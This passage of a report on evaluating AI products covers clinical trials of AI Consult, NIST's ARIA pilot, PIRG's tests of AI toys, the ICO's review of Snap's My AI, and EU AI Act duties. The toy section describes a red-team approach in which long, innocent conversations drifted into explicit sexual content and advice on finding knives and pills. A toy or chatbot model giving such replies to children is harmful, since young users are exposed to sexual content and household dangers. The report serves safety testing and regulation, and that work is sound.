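The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. It may also have understated the tool's effect, because some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. Officers with access in that study began to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared, and those who later joined the comparison group may have kept those habits.

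Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist confirmed. She said the child would otherwise have gone home. If the defect had caused no trouble for 14 days, the trial could have recorded a successful visit whether or not she had noticed the signs.

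The family physicians found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans among officers with the tool, so the improvement in the first study was probably not just due to OpenAI's involvement. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 4% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to measure its effect in routine care.

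### NIST's three kinds of test

NIST's pilot, ARIA 0.1, covered seven text chatbots from five organisations (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025). The organisations had built the chatbots for one or more of three tasks, and NIST tested them itself. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes the object of study as "the combined system of models and people".

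The tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot has to discuss a series without revealing anything that happens after a chosen episode, much as another product might have to withhold dangerous information. Meal Planner tests whether the chatbot adapts to allergies and diets, to represent the risk of serving some groups of people worse than others. Pathfinder tests whether it states false things confidently when giving travel advice.

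Every chatbot went through three kinds of test. In model testing, NIST sent fixed prompts. Those for Meal Planner included requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs that would suit a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a $50 budget. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules by revealing a spoiler or withholding information it should have given. In field testing, people chose their own series, meal or trip and chatted for as long as they liked. Afterwards they said whether the information was helpful and whether they would, for example, cook the meal.

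Trained annotators also labelled the conversations, which was difficult even when the subject was television spoilers. In 111 of 741 judgements on whether a chatbot had broken a rule, the annotator could not decide (NIST, 2025).

According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), NIST converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the chatbot is unreliable or unsuited to its task. It then summarised the answers for each of the three kinds of test, mostly by averaging, and used the highest result as the overall score. The published examples cover one chatbot for each task and draw on 196 conversations, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

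| Task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The three kinds of test gave conflicting results, and each chatbot did worst on a different kind. With model testing alone, NIST would have missed most of the problems with TV Spoilers and might have rejected a meal planner that its users quite liked. The overall score also depends heavily on the rule for combining results. An average would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30. Under NIST's rule, adding another kind of test can raise a score but never lower it.

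Greenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the model may handle isolated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real requests. The prompts make the last two explanations quite plausible. Several begin with phrases such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", which would be confusing without the earlier conversation. One asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

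Field testers reported no spoilers from the TV Spoilers chatbot, which gave it a score of 0 on that question, but it scored 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. It may have avoided spoilers partly by saying too little. Annotators who read the field testers' conversations did find broken rules, though these could include withholding harmless information as well as revealing spoilers. A viewer who hasn't seen the later episodes may also be unable to recognise a spoiler.

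These explanations are tentative because the samples are small and the scores have no confidence intervals. NIST warns against using the scores to rank the chatbots. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same chatbot, a fault that affects one user in 20 would have had a 38% chance of affecting none of them.

### What each design can establish, and its cost

| Design | Duration | People involved | What it can measure |
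|---|---|---|---|
| Review of AI Consult's first version | Three months of existing records | 1,469 past visits | How often advice was harmful, and whether notes changed |
| Penda and OpenAI's study | 11 weeks | About 20,600 visits with the tool | The effect on errors in the notes |
| Randomised trial | 12 weeks, plus follow-up | About 4,900 patients seen with the tool | The effect on patients, if large |
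| NIST's pilot | About 18 months from plan to report | 19 field testers and 51 red teamers in the published examples | Differences between scripted, hostile and ordinary use |

NIST's volunteers risked little more than having a television series spoiled or getting a bad recipe. These low stakes made the tests safe but limit what they show. People who say they would probably cook a meal may not do so, and people may check advice more carefully when they are ill than when they are taking part in an experiment.

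Penda's patients faced risks in both groups. In the first study, the tool produced several red warnings about a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, but the officer was in the comparison group and could not see them. The patient later died. Hiding a product's advice from clinicians protects patients when the advice is bad, but it also withholds advice that could help them. Penda could have sent the most serious hidden warnings to a supervisor, though this would have made the comparison less clean.

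In the first Penda study, an ethics committee accepted the clinics' general consent form. In the second, a trial, researchers obtained written consent from each patient or a guardian, and an independent safety board could recommend stopping early.

Serious harm is hard to rule out even with thousands of patients. The trial's reviewers attributed none of the six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to AI Consult. But by the 3/*n* rule, even with no such harm among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean more than 250 patients harmed. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting a modest change in rare events would take over 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

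The model itself cost about four US cents per patient, much less than the staff time did. In the first study, a typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, however, the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

The results also become outdated quickly. OpenAI had released several stronger models by the time the trial appeared in 2026, and Penda had designed AI Consult to make GPT-4o easy to replace. Penda could test a new model on old records within days, then run it silently for a few weeks to see how often it raised a red warning. To learn whether officers would trust the new warnings, Penda would have to show them to officers who were treating patients.

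## The Kumma teddy bear: a product tested by outsiders after it was sold

Penda and the organisations in NIST's pilot agreed to have their products tested, but FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, had no part in the best-known test of its talking teddy bear, Kumma. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought one of the $99 bears and reported in November 2025 that the toy explained sexual fetishes and told users where to find knives. OpenAI, whose model the bear used, cut off FoloToy's access. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, but Kumma was back on sale 11 days after the report.

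### What the testers heard

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth kept losing its internet connection. The three were Kumma; Miko 3, a small robot with wheels and a screen; and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name.

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on a website. The researchers held down a button in its paw to speak to it, and the bear answered through a speaker. Some conversations were brief, and others lasted between ten minutes and an hour.

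| | Kumma | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's age | No setting | Set to 5 | Set to 5 |
| Dangerous objects | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Said where to find plastic bags | Said where to find plastic bags and matches |
| Adult subjects, short conversations | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Usually claimed not to be sure | Usually suggested asking a grown-up |
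| Adult subjects, long conversations | Discussed sex explicitly | Kept to its limits | Remembered a few messages at most |

In one conversation, a researcher talked to Kumma about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and innocent ideas for a date before mentioning "kink". The bear listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it became more graphic and brought up subjects itself, including sexual role play between teachers and students.

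The researchers were adults, and in the most explicit conversation one of them kept asking about sex. They acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. But a child could repeat a word heard from an older sibling, and because Kumma tended to add new sexual subjects, one word might be enough to start such a conversation. The researchers published examples without counting failures, so their test shows that these conversations could happen but not how often. The possibility alone is enough to justify stopping sales of a children's toy.

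Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but only when it was running Mistral Large, a model from another developer. FoloToy let owners switch models, so the bear needed separate tests with each one.

### Why a general model needs more help in a toy

Much of what Kumma said would be acceptable from an assistant for adults. An adult may ask what "kink" means, or where the knives are likely to be in a rented flat they have just moved into, and refusing either request would be a false refusal. The same answers are failures when the listener is four years old, so a developer cannot train a model to give one reply that suits both adults and young children.

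Unless the product supplies the child's age and rules that suit it, the model's only information about who is using the bear also has to be inferred from the conversation. Safeguards that are common for adults may not work for young children. Kumma said that knives might be in a kitchen drawer or a block on the countertop, and only then recommended asking an adult for help. A young child could easily forget that advice but remember where to look for the knives.

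OpenAI told the researchers that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it let toymakers build products on them for much younger children. It required the toymakers to "keep minors safe" and prevent their exposure to sexual or violent content. A toymaker could perhaps add enough safeguards to do this, but a child's safety would then depend heavily on the toymaker.

Kumma had no age setting, no limit on how long a child could use it and no alert for parents when a conversation became worrying. FoloToy advertised a way to monitor the child's experience, but Murray and colleagues found no record of their conversations with the bear. Parents could enter information about their child, but the bear did not seem to use it.

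The researchers could not see Kumma's system prompt or any filters. FoloToy had probably given the model some instructions for talking to children, since the bear called the listener "little buddy" when explaining how to light a match. If so, the instructions were too weak for long conversations. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safety training can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Microsoft had a similar problem with Bing Chat.

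An output filter with rules for young children could have helped, because it can check each reply separately, however long the conversation has lasted. An explanation of sexual role play is unsuitable for a five-year-old at any point in a conversation. Kumma either had no such filter or had one that was far too lenient.

Miko 3 avoided the problem because it retained almost nothing from one question to the next. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then immediately asked what it was, the robot could not tell him. This made it a dull companion, but it also meant that a conversation was unlikely to drift towards sex. Curio's Grok retained more and still kept to its limits. It talked about Norse warriors but would not give the child a weapon in the game.

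### Off sale and back again

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice*. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys and was carrying out an internal safety audit. The audit was to cover the model's safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children, according to a company statement quoted in OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*.

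FoloToy announced on 24 November that it was selling the toys again. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the company described its audit as a "full week" of review, testing and improvements. FoloToy said in its announcement that it had started an audit, strengthened its content moderation and child-safety safeguards, and introduced new safety rules through its cloud system. It did not publish results, name an outside auditor or say whether anyone had repeated the long conversations.

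A week may be enough to test one simple product, but FoloToy had promised to audit all its products, and Kumma alone offered several AI models. The company could have run many hour-long conversations with simulated children, but it has not said that it did.

It is also unclear which model the bear used when it returned. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's website. Gizmodo's *AI teddy bear that talked fetishes and knives is back* reported that the site still described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o". On 27 November, AFP found a statement on the site that Kumma now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Some of these descriptions may have been out of date, or the bear may have offered several options.

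In 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 when OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked, according to Landymore in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer used, or it may have regained access through a new account or another company. Parents could not tell which model the toy used, and a test of the old model would not have shown whether the new one was safe.

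### Who could have found the fault first

FoloToy had the best opportunity to find and fix the fault, because it could test the bear before selling it and could read and change the instructions it had given the model. The researchers found the fault in less than an hour of conversation, without special equipment. An employee could have found it in an afternoon by chatting with the bear about cartoons for a while and then raising an adult subject.

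OpenAI could have detected the problem without testing the bear, because GPT-4o's replies came from its own service. It told PIRG that it monitored use of its models and offered companies tools for detecting harmful content. Yet OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG reported the conversations. Its monitoring may have missed them, or it may have flagged them but nobody acted. A system that looks for prohibited content may also allow an explicit conversation if it applies its rules for adults. OpenAI would have to know that the customer makes toys to apply stricter rules.

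PIRG later tested whether AI companies ask developers what they plan to build. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that the group signed up for access to the companies' models under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the planned product. Only Anthropic asked how the group would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. Google prohibits developers from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's models.

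If OpenAI used a form to ask companies whether their products were for children, it would at least have a list of the honest toymakers, whose products it could monitor more closely or test. Dishonest toymakers could lie, and OpenAI cannot test every product that uses its models. PIRG found more than 20 toys that appeared to use OpenAI's models. Buying one of each would cost about $2,000 at Kumma's price. Without such checks, usage rules mainly give a developer grounds to punish a company after someone else has found a problem.

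PIRG's researchers had the least access. They could not inspect the bear's instructions or logs, so they could describe the failure but not identify its cause. They did, however, test the same toy a family would receive, and they did not need FoloToy's permission to publish. Deployers in Singapore's Sandbox, by contrast, can keep bad results private.

PIRG also campaigns against AI companions for young children, so it has a reason to emphasise alarming conversations. But it published the researchers' questions alongside some of Kumma's worst answers, and reported that the other toys had stronger safeguards. The more serious limitation is that families were already using the bear when PIRG tested it. A consumer group can also buy only a few of the toys on the market.

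### The 2026 retests

In January 2026, Common Sense Media, another American group, tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu. It judged 27% of their replies unsuitable for children (*AI Risk Assessment AI Toys*, 2026). This percentage depends on what the testers asked, so the share in a child's ordinary conversations with these toys could be different.

PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report, published in November 2026. Kumma and Miko 3 had both improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. But Kumma's improvement was probably incomplete. Kumma appears to have been one of the seven toys, and all seven gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, according to a PIRG employee quoted in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*.

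Two other toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, had sexually explicit conversations with the researchers. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. A 15-minute test could have missed the weakening in both toys.

The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A limit on conversation length like Bing Chat's would therefore do little to make this toy safer. A teenager could lead the panda into an explicit conversation one evening, and a younger sister could continue it the next morning. Testers need to check what happens after a restart, and parents need a way to erase the toy's memory.

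Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys PIRG had flagged. Before selling an AI toy, retailers could ask for evidence that it was tested in long conversations, but this would not have stopped FoloToy from selling Kumma on its own website.

### Rules for what a toy says

American law requires independent testing of children's products for hazards such as lead, sharp edges and small parts. A toymaker may have to prove that a bear's eyes will not come off and choke a child, without having to test what the bear says. In November 2026, Danny Katz, who runs PIRG's Colorado branch, said there were still "very few rules and regulations" on safety testing for AI toys, according to Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?*.

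Privacy law covers part of the problem. Companies must get a parent's consent before collecting data from a young child, but Murray and colleagues could start talking to Kumma without giving consent. Age labels offer limited protection. Common Sense Media found toys labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertisements showed children aged three to eight.

Politicians have mostly responded with proposals and requests for information. In October 2025, two US senators announced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. That December, senators asked FoloToy and five other companies what safeguards they used (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys Exposing Children*, 2025). In March 2026, two other senators urged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate how companies market AI toys (Office of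 Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

Campaigners have also asked toymakers to disclose how they test their products, in a letter described in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*. For Kumma, useful disclosures would include which model the toy uses, how long the test conversations lasted and how many of them failed.

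## What the law asks of product makers: Snap's My AI and the EU AI Act

No American law required FoloToy to test what its bear told children, but British data protection law already required some companies to assess an AI product's risks before releasing it. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated whether Snap had done this properly for My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat that runs on OpenAI's technology. The European Union's AI Act goes further and sets separate duties for companies that supply models and companies that build products on them.

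### My AI's launch

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). It launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February and opened it to all UK users on 19 April.

When a user sent a message, Snap passed it to OpenAI along with some of the user's earlier messages, their city if they had shared their location, whether they were under 18, and Snap's rules for how My AI should reply. Snap then checked the model's answer against a list of terms and replaced it with an error message if any of them appeared. For messages on certain subjects, Snap showed vetted information and self-help resources instead. If a message suggested the user wanted to buy something, Snap also sent it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement for the reply.

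Many of My AI's first users were children. When only subscribers had access, 35.5% of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. In a later count, that age group made up 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users.

Under UK law, a company that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first write a data protection impact assessment. The assessment must describe what the company will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list the safeguards. If the risk would still be high with those safeguards, the company must consult the ICO before it starts using the data. The duty fell on Snap, not OpenAI, because Snap decided why and how My AI used people's data.

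Snap dated its first assessment 24 February, three days before the launch. It met the ICO on 20 April, the day after opening My AI to everyone, and then declined to share the assessment, calling it a "live document". The ICO formally demanded it in May and by 5 June had complete copies of four versions. On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, proposing to stop My AI from using UK users' data until Snap had written an adequate assessment. My AI had several million UK users at the time, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

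### What the first four assessments lacked

The ICO provisionally found gaps in every required part of the assessments. Snap had not adequately explained how it used conversations to choose advertisements, or how long it kept each kind of data. It had also failed to clearly describe the sensitive information users might share, such as their ethnicity or sexual orientation. The ICO cited Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's replies as evidence that users did share such information.

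In the section on risks, Snap rated the likelihood and severity of each harm in a single word, without giving reasons. It wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the first two versions contained no extra safeguards for this age group. In all four versions, Snap said its internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of someone tracking users' conversations, but it did not describe those policies.

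The first three versions relied on another safeguard, a notice shown when someone first used My AI that told users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later moved this advice to a support page, where users were presumably less likely to see it, and did not record why.

All four versions recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted", which would have required Snap to consult the ICO before the launch. A senior Snap executive said in a signed witness statement that the company had judged the risk to be medium and that someone had recorded it incorrectly. The ICO accepted this, so it found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. But it noted that nobody had corrected the error in four versions, although Snap described its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous". The document probably had little influence on the launch if nobody noticed its most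 alarming entry.

### What the accepted version added

Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November 2023, which described step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft did with a message, who at Snap could read it and how long each company kept it. Snap identified seven risks, including harmful or misleading replies, unauthorised access to conversations, and teenagers relying on the chatbot for emotional support. For each risk, Snap gave reasons for its ratings, explained how the safeguards helped, and listed other safeguards it had rejected. It assessed the risks to users aged 13 to 17 separately, using the 15 principles in the ICO's code for children's online services.

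The table shows four of Snap's ratings. Snap gave all four risks the same severity, "significant".

| Risk | Likelihood | Overall risk before safeguards | Risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content, including advertisements | Probable | High | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | High | Low |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Medium | Low |
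| Users of any age share sensitive information | Probable | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are more informative than the old ones, but they are still judgements. Snap rated three of the risks "probable" and "significant", but called two of them high and the other medium. In its decision, the ICO did not explain the difference or mention any measurement behind the drop from high to low in the second row. Snap could have tested the notice by showing it to 200 teenagers and asking them what My AI would do with their messages.

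Snap's safeguards for teenagers were more specific. It estimated each user's age and used either the estimate or the age the user had declared, whichever was lower. It flagged users under 18 to OpenAI's model so that the model would give suitable answers about subjects such as alcohol, whereas Kumma had no age setting. Snap wrote its opening notice in language teenagers could understand and told them to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and by February 2024 they could switch it off. My AI also refused to write school essays.

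The revised notice reached iPhones on 18 December and Android phones on 22 December, about four weeks after the date from which the ICO considered the assessment compliant. This was allowed because an assessment can list safeguards that a company still plans to introduce. But during those four weeks, someone who read the assessment would have misunderstood what users saw.

### What the ICO did not decide

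The ICO reviewed Snap's documents under data protection law, and its decision describes no technical test of the chatbot. It is therefore unclear whether safeguards such as the age signal worked. Testers could have checked the age signal by sending the same 500 questions about alcohol, sex and self-harm from an account for a 15-year-old and another for a 25-year-old, then repeating them after a long, friendly conversation. If the replies had been the same for both ages, the signal would not have been working as a safeguard.

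Snap concluded that people would probably be "more tentative" about sharing personal information with My AI than with older services such as search engines. This seems doubtful for a product that Snap had called an "AI best friend" in one of its documents. The ICO made no finding on whether the conclusion was reasonable, because it was checking only whether Snap had considered the question. It also did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data or kept it for too long.

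The ICO also made no final ruling on the assessment that Snap had relied on at launch. It found that Snap complied "as of 22 November 2023", almost nine months after My AI's release. The ICO published the decision on 19 June 2024, according to *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, by Ruth Boardman, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird. In a statement on the case, the ICO (2024) called its investigation a "warning shot for industry" and promised to keep monitoring My AI.

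The investigation was a weak deterrent. Snap had operated the chatbot for months on assessments that the ICO said treated risk in a "cursory" way, and the ICO neither fined it nor ordered it to stop. Another company might conclude that it could launch first and write a proper assessment when somebody asked. But the investigation led to a clearer notice and a much better account of the risks. A tester could also learn from that account that many users were children and which safeguards were supposed to protect them.

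### The AI Act's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a test of the product itself. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and another for AI systems, the finished products that people use. The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they were already selling. The rules for systems depend on the use and are strictest for uses the Act classifies as high-risk. These include recruitment and credit scoring, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

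The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

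A company that launches a high-risk system before the new date doesn't have to follow the rules until it significantly changes the system's design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without the required review. Replacing its underlying model might count as a significant change, but the amendments have no specific rule on this.

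General chatbots such as Bing Chat and My AI are not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, and neither are AI shop assistants that handle refunds. Their makers mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

One new rule on safeguards applies to products in every risk category. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned companies from marketing systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and also systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the company hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The preamble lists possible measures inside the model, such as cleaning the training data and teaching it to refuse, and around it, such as filters and abuse detection. To count as adequate, the measures must "demonstrably prevent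 or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A company would struggle to show this without measuring how well its safeguards work, so a written description like Snap's would probably not be enough.

### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

Suppose a software firm in Lyon buys access to a model from a large American developer. It adds a system prompt and a feature that searches applicants' CVs, and sells the result as a tool that ranks candidates. A hotel chain uses the tool to decide whom to interview.

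Under the Act, the software firm is the "provider" of the tool and the hotel chain is its "deployer". The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use (quoted in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). This report has so far used "deployer" more broadly, to include companies that put a model into a product, as the software firm does.

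| Company | Name in the Act | What it has to evaluate | What it has to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The model, including its gravest risks if it is among the most powerful | Information about the model to the software firm, and test results to the authorities on request |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk AI system | The whole tool, including its accuracy, bias and security | Instructions to the hotel chain, and evidence of compliance to the authorities on request |
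| Hotel chain | Deployer | How the tool performs in use | Problems to the software firm, and notice to applicants that it uses the tool |

The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, including its evaluation results, and give this documentation to the authorities if they ask. It must also prepare information for companies that build on the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the text of the Act that sets out both duties. The information for other companies has to help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the Act's minimum list of contents does not include evaluation results. The software firm might therefore learn how long a CV the model can accept but not how often the model invents qualifications.

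A separate duty could fill this gap. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that in 2026, EU negotiators extended this duty to suppliers of general-purpose models and made breaches punishable. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But this duty will also apply only from December 2027, and a small firm in Lyon has little power to negotiate with a large developer. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for models, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

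The software firm has the most to test. The high-risk rules address bias, poor accuracy, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, among other risks. The firm must test the tool before selling it, using measures and thresholds set in advance. IMDA similarly recommends setting pass marks before testing. To check for bias, the firm could adapt the tests that AIDX ran for JobStreet. It may use real data on applicants' ethnicity or health only if artificial or anonymised data would not work, and only with strict safeguards.

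The company selling the recruitment tool also has to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the Act's requirements, according to the law firm Freshfields. The company can do this itself. Of the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The law therefore requires a review of the tool separate from the developer's review of the model, but that review doesn't have to be independent of the company selling the tool.

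The hotel chain must follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and watch for problems. If a town council used the tool instead, it would also have to assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights. It could reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment like the one Snap wrote.

A hotel chain that didn't want to pay for a recruitment tool might ask a general office assistant to rank its applicants instead. By giving the assistant this high-risk purpose, the chain could legally become its provider, with all the duties the Lyon firm would have had. The assistant's maker would have to give the chain technical documents, disclose known failures and let it test the system. But the maker can avoid this by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. That is fair to a company that never intended such a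 use, but the prohibition, like OpenAI's rules for toymakers, does little to protect people if nobody checks whether customers obey it.

Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which supervises the American developer's model, and a national authority, which supervises the Lyon firm's recruitment tool. An investigator who suspects that the model is causing biased rankings may therefore need information from a company outside the national authority's control. The Act lets the authority ask the AI Office to obtain it, which should work but may take time. If the developer had built the tool itself, the AI Office would generally supervise both the model and the tool.

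### When changing the model brings new duties

The Lyon firm might become a model provider if it fine-tunes the model, but not if it only writes a system prompt or attaches documents. Under Commission guidance of 18 July 2025, described in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the range of tasks the model can do, its capabilities or its most serious risks. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

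Few product makers will come near this threshold. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, so the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. The firm fine-tunes it on 50,000 old job applications of about 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or 100 million tokens in total. A common estimate of the computing needed is:

calculations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

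If this model has 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> calculations, roughly 1/80,000 of the threshold. The firm would still have to review its recruitment tool, but it would have no duties as a model provider. Even if the fine-tuning exceeded the threshold, those duties would cover only the firm's modification, not the developer's original work.

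The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to safety because even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The maker of a high-risk system might find this in its required tests, but a company that fine-tuned a model for a general chatbot would have no equivalent duty to look for it.

### Why product reviews cannot cover the gravest risks

Developers of the most powerful models have additional duties. They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate the model by trying to make it misbehave. The risks listed in the Act's preamble include help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

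The European Commission justifies rules for models partly by arguing that one model can be the basis for many products. This argument is strong for the gravest risks, because a filter protects only its own product. Suppose 1,000 products use a model that can give real help with a biological weapon, and each independently has a 99% chance of having an adequate filter. The chance that all 1,000 filters are adequate is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000. Someone who wants the information needs only one product with a bad filter. They might also buy access to the model directly and avoid every product's filter.

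Product makers are also badly placed to do this work. A recruitment firm has no biologists who could judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and giving 1,000 companies the material needed to test for this would be reckless. The firm also has less reason to worry about biological attacks than about unfair rankings. An unfair ranking harms its customers' applicants and may lose the firm business, but the victims of an attack would probably have no connection with the recruitment tool that helped the attacker.

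But a model provider cannot foresee every use. The American developer doesn't know which jobs the hotel chain will advertise, and OpenAI could not have judged My AI's effect on teenagers without knowing what instructions Snap would give the model and how many teenagers would use it. A model may also become more dangerous inside a product, as in Bloomberg's experiments. A company could also connect it to specialist databases or laboratory equipment that its developer never tested it with.

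For ordinary harms such as unfair rankings or invented refund policies, this is a good reason to leave much of the testing to product makers. It is less persuasive for weapons, because the developer only needs to estimate what the model could do in the most dangerous plausible product, rather than predict every product. The developer can test the model as an attacker might use it, with weakened refusals and access to a browser, programming tools and scientific databases. If the model still gives little useful help with a weapon, most products built on it are unlikely to change that.

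If the model does give useful help, restricting the model itself has a drawback, because it also restricts every product that uses the model. A vaccine company may have good reasons to ask questions that the developer has trained the model to refuse. The developer could offer the company a less restricted version after checking its identity and how it will control access.

A product that adds its own dangerous capability needs a different arrangement. If a company wants to let a model operate an automated chemistry laboratory, the developer's earlier tests may not apply, and the company may not know enough about the model to test the product alone. The company and the developer could review the product together before anyone uses it, as Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to do for their most capable models.
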